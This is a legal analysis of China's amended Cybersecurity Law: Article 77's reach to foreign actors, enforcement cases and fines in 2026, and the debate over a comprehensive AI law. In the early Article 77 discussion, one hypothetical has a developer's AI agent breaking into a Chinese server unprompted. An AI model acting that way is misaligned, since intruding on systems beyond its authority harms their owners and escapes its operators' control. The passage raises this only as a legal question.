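Article 77 clearly covers a foreign hacker who breaks into a small Chinese online shop and copies its customer list. The old article did not, because the shop is not critical infrastructure, although criminal law might have applied. If the authorities considered the theft serious enough, they could also freeze any money the hacker kept in China. Most hackers will keep none there, so the practical effect will usually be small. MLex's *Tech company in China's Zhejiang fined over data breach* (2026) reports that overseas hackers got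 into a Hangzhou technology company's database through a weak password. The reported penalties were for the company, which received a warning, an order to correct the fault and a fine of 50,000 yuan.

It is much less clear whether the law reaches an AI developer with no service in China. Suppose a European company publishes a model that anyone can download, and a criminal uses it to write malware that disables a Chinese hospital's network. Article 2 still generally limits the law to networks in mainland China. The developer runs no network there, so it has none of a network operator's duties and does not owe Chinese regulators log files, incident reports or safety tests. Article 77 is the exception, and whether it applies depends on whether publishing the model was an activity that "endangers" China's cybersecurity.

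The better reading is that it was not. Article 29 (old 27), which bans hacking and assistance with it, covers tools made "specifically" for intrusion and help given knowingly. A general model is not such a tool, and its developer did not know about the attack. But Article 77 does not refer to Article 29 or mention intent, and CMS noted in 2025 that the authorities had not clarified what counts as endangering cybersecurity. Several variations are open:

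- The developer learns that criminals are using its model against Chinese networks and does nothing.
- It sells a model trained specifically to find and exploit vulnerabilities.
- Its own AI agent breaks into a Chinese server without anyone having told it to.

Article 77 should not cover a model that merely gives answers banned in China, since the law defines cybersecurity in terms of working networks and protected data, not content. Regulators can instead use Article 52 (formerly Article 50) to have such information from abroad blocked.

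### Enforcement in 2026

Regulators have applied the new articles, mostly in small cases. In one of the clearest, published by Xinhuanet in November 2026, police in Ningde, Fujian province, found that a company had poor security rules and that unauthorised people could access its core equipment. They cited Articles 23 and 61 under their new numbers, warned the company and gave it a deadline. They did not fine it, although the amended law, unlike the old one, allowed an immediate fine of up to 50,000 yuan.

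扬子晚报's *公安部公布网络安全行政执法10起典型案例* (2026), a newspaper's reprint of a police ministry notice, counts 38,000 administrative cases in the 2026 campaign over neglected duties to protect networks, data or personal information. In one case, criminals took over a Qingdao company's platform and used it to make fraudulent phone calls. The company had no firewall, had not kept the required logs and had left a weakness in its administrator account. The notice mentions an "administrative penalty" but does not give its size.

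The CAC's September notice is similar. A Shanghai electronics company had used a weak administrator password since 2020, and in April 2026 attackers planted code that filled search results for its website with illegal content. Regulators had already told a hospital in Henan to fix its systems, but when they came back it still had 700 vulnerabilities, 73 of them high-risk and exploitable. They fined the company, the hospital and the responsible manager at the hospital. The notice cites the Cybersecurity Law in each case but gives no article numbers or fine amounts, so readers cannot tell which penalty grade the regulators used.

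On 6 February 2026, Beijing's internet regulator fined the short-video platform Kuaishou 119.1 million yuan after pornographic videos flooded its livestreams. Cao (2026), in *Video platform hit with fine by Beijing cyberspace authorities*, reports that the regulator found Kuaishou had not dealt promptly with vulnerabilities and had not immediately stopped or removed the illegal content. The regulator imposed the fine under the Cybersecurity Law and the Administrative Penalty Law, according to MLex's *Chinese app Kuaishou fined 119.1 million yuan for cybersecurity, content lapses* (2026).

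Kuaishou's $17 million fine was probably not imposed under the amendment. The livestreams took place on 22 December 2025, according to Caixin's *Kuaishou Hit With $17 Million Fine After Livestreaming Breakdown* (2026), ten days before the new text took effect. Chinese regulators normally apply the law in force at the time of the offence, unless the new one is milder. Neither version of the law explains the size of the fine, which is nearly twelve times the new maximum for a single violation and more than two hundred times the old maximum for content failures. The regulator may have counted many violations separately or included confiscated earnings in the total, but Cao's account of its statement gives no calculation. If it did count violations separately, the 10 million yuan ceiling protects large platforms much less than it appears to.

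## The amendment and the case for a separate AI law

The amendment raised the fines for breaching duties that AI companies already had, but added no new duties. A comprehensive AI law would be a single national statute that defines AI, names a regulator, sets duties for developers, providers and users, and penalizes breaches. China instead adds AI clauses to existing laws and leaves the detail to departmental rules on particular uses, such as chatbots and face swaps.

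AI provisions in other laws can be more detailed than Article 20. In August 2026 the NPC Standing Committee reviewed a draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law with a chapter on autonomous vehicles, according to Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026). A country with a general AI law would still need such a chapter. The dispute in China is therefore mostly about timing and whether the 2025 amendment was a substitute for a general law or a step toward one.

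### The AI bill in the yearly plans

Every year, the State Council publishes a legislative plan covering the bills it will draft and send to the Standing Committee, and the Standing Committee publishes one covering the bills it will review.

Caixin's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025), published the day after the amendment passed, describes the new article as part of a shift away from a single AI law, which had "stalled". According to a digest attached to the report, which Caixin labels as AI-generated, the State Council's plans for 2023 and 2024 both listed a draft AI law to be submitted for review. The 2025 plan listed no such bill and referred only to advancing legislative work for AI's "healthy development".

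The digest gives the correct sequence but overstates how far the bill had progressed. The State Council's plans list the bills it will submit that year separately from those it is preparing to submit (预备提请), and the AI bill was in the second group in both years. So in 2025 the State Council dropped a bill it was still preparing and had never published.

### Substitute or step

Caixin's report presents the amendment as a substitute for the stalled law. Its digest cites Zhang Yanlai, the head of a Zhejiang law firm, who considered AI clauses in existing laws more practical because a comprehensive law was not ready. His view is also compatible with seeing the clauses as a step towards such a law, as Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, does in the July 2026 Legal Daily interview *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置*. Zhi describes China's path as rules for separate fields first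 and a unified AI law once conditions are ripe, and he counts the Cybersecurity Law's new AI provisions among the foundations already laid.

If the amendment had been a substitute, officials should have stopped promising a general law after October 2025. They promised it more often.

| Date in 2026 | Speaker or document | Wording on AI legislation |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Standing Committee's yearly report | "Strengthen research" (加强……立法研究) |
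| March | Minister of justice | Speed up research |
| 11 May | Standing Committee's plan | Research and drafting, with review "as circumstances allow" (视情安排审议) |
| 11 May | State Council's plan | Speed up comprehensive legislation |
| Late May | Vice-minister of justice | Speed up "research and advancement" (研究推进) of comprehensive legislation |
| 31 July | Planning agency | Speed up the legislative process for the AI law |
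| 3 November | Planning agency | Speed up "basic, comprehensive" legislation (基础性综合性立法) |

The wording grows firmer over the year, but the speakers also change, and the weakest phrase comes from the legislature. In the NPC Standing Committee's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会工作报告* (2026), the chairman, Zhao Leji, named dozens of laws to make or revise during the year and mentioned AI only afterwards, as a field for research. Xu Anbiao, a Standing Committee member, told Global Times (2026) that AI legislation was a global problem and needed a balance between regulating the technology and protecting it.

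The firmer statements come from the executive, which can draft a bill but cannot schedule its review. CCTV News covered the vice-minister's remarks in May. Only Jiang Yi, spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency, referred to "the AI law" (人工智能法), according to Securities Times' *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026). In November, Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head at the same agency, spoke more broadly of basic and comprehensive legislation. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that Wang also promised faster work on laws for data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, so the agency's policy is to pursue comprehensive and specific legislation at the same time.

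### Scheduled bills and preparatory projects

The two plans of 11 May are better evidence than the speeches because they distinguish bills scheduled for the year from work that may or may not lead to a bill. The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026) schedules 15 bills for continued review and 19 for a first review. AI appears only at the end of a third list, of preparatory projects (预备审议项目), which the Standing Committee will review only if circumstances allow.

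AI has a weak position even among these projects. Most of the others are listed by title, such as the Telecommunications Law, while AI is one of several subject areas at the end, alongside online violence and the tax system. The plan refers only to "legislative projects" on AI's healthy development, which could mean a single statute or several smaller ones.

A preparatory project can still move quickly. A revision of the Lawyers Law was on the same list in May, and the Standing Committee reviewed a draft in August. But the State Council's plan also included the Lawyers Law among 14 bills to submit in 2026, with the Ministry of Justice as drafter, according to China IP Law Update's translation, *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). AI legislation is not among those 14 bills or the 28 further bills under preparation. It appears only in the preface, so the plan assigns no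 ministry to draft it. Headlines such as MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) could easily give readers the mistaken impression that a bill was due that year.

Both plans allow bills that are not on their lists if the Party leadership wants them. A revision of the National Defense Mobilization Law was on none of the Standing Committee's lists, yet it had its second reading in August. An AI bill could be introduced the same way, but none had been by the November session, whose agenda the NPCSC Legislative Affairs Commission announced on 30 October. The lawmakers passed laws on subjects from cross-border corruption to Antarctica. On AI, they ratified an agreement to set up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, as Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports.

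Work on narrower rules has also continued. On 26 November the National Data Administration published draft opinions with twelve measures on data for AI, according to a Xinhua report in Legal Daily. The measures cover the lawful use of data in training, payment for data, and liability when data is transferred.

Caixin's reading was a fair description of 2025, but the promises made in 2026 have made it partly out of date. The AI bill's formal position is still weaker than in 2023, when it had a title and a place among the bills under preparation. Article 20 is better described as a stopgap than as a step towards a separate AI law, because it put AI into a national law when no AI bill was ready. The Standing Committee's March report sums up the amendment as strengthening liability, data security and the protection of personal information, and does not mention AI.

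### The argument for sector rules first

Zhi gives the fullest defence of waiting. He credits what Chinese officials call "small, fast and flexible" law-making (小快灵) with solving specific problems such as the misuse of face recognition. He argues that AI's uses vary too much between industries for one set of rules. A program that reads X-rays and one that recommends shoes carry different risks, and a rule for one industry can be more exact than a rule for all of them. In his view, a law that tried to cover everything would end up as a set of empty principles. Meanwhile, court cases, local laws and legislative experiments would provide the experience needed for a unified law later.

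Zhi's point about variety is a good reason to keep the rules for hospitals out of a general law, but it does not justify delaying an answer to questions that arise in every industry, such as whether the developer or the user of a faulty system pays for the harm. As for vagueness, a narrow amendment can also contain empty principles. Article 20 is a product of the piecemeal method, and it is as general as anything Zhi fears.

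Zhi also sets three conditions for a unified law. Legislators must understand how AI develops, know its uses and the industry well enough to decide what to regulate and how strictly, and have a firm grasp of the existing rules and how regulators apply them. He does not say how to tell when any of these conditions is met. The first is the most troublesome because AI keeps changing, so the condition could go unmet for decades.

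Zhi does not want to wait on everything. For the next three to five years, he asks for rules on training data and data ownership, and for a clear division of liability between developers, providers and users. He would also move algorithm filing, transparency duties and safety assessments from departmental rules to a higher legal rank. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), an English version of the interview, obscures this last request by calling the current rules "administrative regulations", the usual English term for the State Council's regulations. Zhi's word, 规章, covers departmental rules. His list includes much of what a comprehensive law would be expected to contain.

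### A framework law

Dai Xin, deputy dean of Peking University's law school, suggests in the same interview what a general law could contain without repeating every industry's rules. At its core would be an "issue framework" (议题框架) and a "governance framework" (治理框架). The first would guide or require everyone in the industry to consider certain social values and rights. The second would set out which body decides what, and by what procedure. Dai would add fixed safety limits, some room for companies to experiment within them, and clear routes to compliance for data, models and applications.

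This partly answers Zhi's worry about vagueness, because a clause that gives one regulator the power to order tests of new models, and tells it how to do so, is both general and precise. Article 20 contains a little of the first part of Dai's scheme, in its mentions of ethics and risk, and none of the second.

A framework law could also disappoint if legislators named the values but could not agree on which regulator should have the power, because it would then be longer than Article 20 without adding much substance.

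### The case against waiting

One argument for a general AI law is that the present rules have low legal rank, so a provider that skips a required safety assessment usually risks no fine. The legislature could change that with a new law, or the State Council could with a regulation, but none of the 24 regulations in the State Council's 2026 plan is specifically about AI.

Separate rules for separate uses also add to the number of procedures companies must complete. A single product may need an algorithm filing, a safety assessment, an ethics review and labels on its output, each under different rules. Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉* (2026) reports that companies complain about repeated compliance work, too many procedures before launch, and the burden on small firms. A sector-first policy tends to make this worse because each new rule brings its own procedure. A law that ranks above these rules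 could merge the procedures or let one assessment serve for several.

The strongest argument for a separate AI law concerns liability and rights. The state-run news magazine Outlook interviewed experts and local legislators for *AI立法地方探路* (2026). They said that local laws and departmental rules could not settle who is responsible for AI, what rights citizens have against it, or how to govern it across regions. They wanted national legislation to establish that an AI system is not a legal person and that humans bear the responsibility, and to divide that responsibility between providers, deployers and users. They also asked for rules on intellectual property in training data and AI output.

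China's Legislation Law reserves the basic rules of civil law for national statutes, so neither a ministry nor a city can write a new system of liability. A city's rule would also be of limited use for a model that a company trains in Hangzhou, runs in a Guizhou data centre and sells to a bank in Guangzhou.

Zhi's side can correctly reply that China's Civil Code already has general rules on harm that judges can apply to AI. The Supreme People's Court has since shown how far judges can apply them.

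### What scholars would add

Several groups of scholars have drafted AI laws. None has official status, but the drafts show what Article 20 leaves out. A team led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model law in 2023. It proposed a national AI authority and a "negative list" of risky AI, which companies could develop or provide only with a permit. A second group, which included Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, published a draft in 2024 that placed heavier duties on "critical AI", which included some powerful general models. Either draft would have let a regulator impose requirements on a developer before release, a power that Article 20 gives to no one.

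In October 2026 four institutes, most of them at Zhejiang University, published a third draft, which they call version 1.0. According to Caixin, it takes up three everyday disputes:

- whether a company may train a model on an illustrator's work without permission;
- how far a provider is liable when a language model gives wrong answers;
- how someone whose face appears in a fake video can gather evidence and assert their rights.

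Scholars told Caixin that it also responds to the companies' complaints about duplicate procedures. Some companies might therefore prefer it to the present rules, even though it adds new burdens.

Some legislators also support the idea. At the NPC's 2025 session, deputies submitted five motions for an AI law or something close to it. In its report, the Standing Committee says the subjects of these motions are already in its legislative plans. That is accurate but, given the preparatory list, is little indication that a law will pass.

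### Local bills and the courts

Zhi expects local laws and court cases to provide experience, and there were many of both in 2026. Shenzhen and Shanghai had passed the first local AI laws in 2022. By October 2026, according to Outlook, Guangzhou's bill was close to its third reading, and bills in Jiangsu province and the cities of Nanjing, Suzhou, Wuxi and Xiamen had reached the first-reading stage. Guangdong province and Hangzhou had published drafts for comment.

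All of these bills have "promotion" in their titles, and much of their content supports industry. But they also contain firm duties. Under Jiangsu's draft, people affected by an algorithm's decision in fields such as health care, finance or justice could demand an explanation they can understand. Hangzhou's draft would provide for action against employers who use AI as a pretext for malicious layoffs. Nanjing and Hangzhou would let companies try out technologies of uncertain risk within set limits. The bills also share a risk-based approach. Shenzhen and Shanghai already require advance assessment for high-risk uses, and disclosure and later checks for the rest.

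This supports Zhi in one respect, because legislators can watch how a right to an explanation works in one province before extending it nationwide. Until then, though, a patient in Jiangsu would have the right and one in neighboring Anhui might not. The similarity of the bills also weakens the case for waiting. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar, told Outlook that it shows a degree of consensus among local legislators. If they agree on how to sort AI by risk, Zhi's condition about understanding existing practice is closer to being met than he implies.

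The Supreme People's Court's opinions of 7 September 2026 are also evidence for both sides. Apart from the rules on fault and notice, their 24 articles answer some of the questions in the Zhejiang draft. Cheng's (2026) Beijing News commentary, *最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性*, explains the main ones. A provider's liability should match its control over the risk and its duty of care, so it cannot escape a copyright claim by pointing out that a machine produced the content. Victims of fake sexual videos can ask for an injunction before the damage becomes irreparable. If a company withholds records without good reason, the court may accept what the other side says they would show. This could decide a self-driving car case, because the manufacturer usually has all the data.

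The court also protected developers. Those who release code modules as free open source and openly describe the modules' functions and risks may escape liability. Training a model on personal information that is already lawfully public is generally not an infringement if the use is reasonable and the person has not clearly refused. That rule covers personal information, not copyright, so it does not resolve the question of the illustrator in the Zhejiang draft.

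Cheng writes that China has no AI law and that judges cannot refuse a case for lack of one, so the court issued the opinions to fill the gap. Zhi could fairly take this as proof that existing law is adequate. But the opinions are only guidance to judges, as the prefix 法发 in their document number shows. A formal judicial interpretation would carry the prefix 法释. The opinions also leave courts to define terms such as "reasonable" use and "necessary measures" in later cases. And a court acts only when someone sues. It can order a company to stop spreading a fake video or to pay for a crash, but it cannot set up a system for testing models before release.
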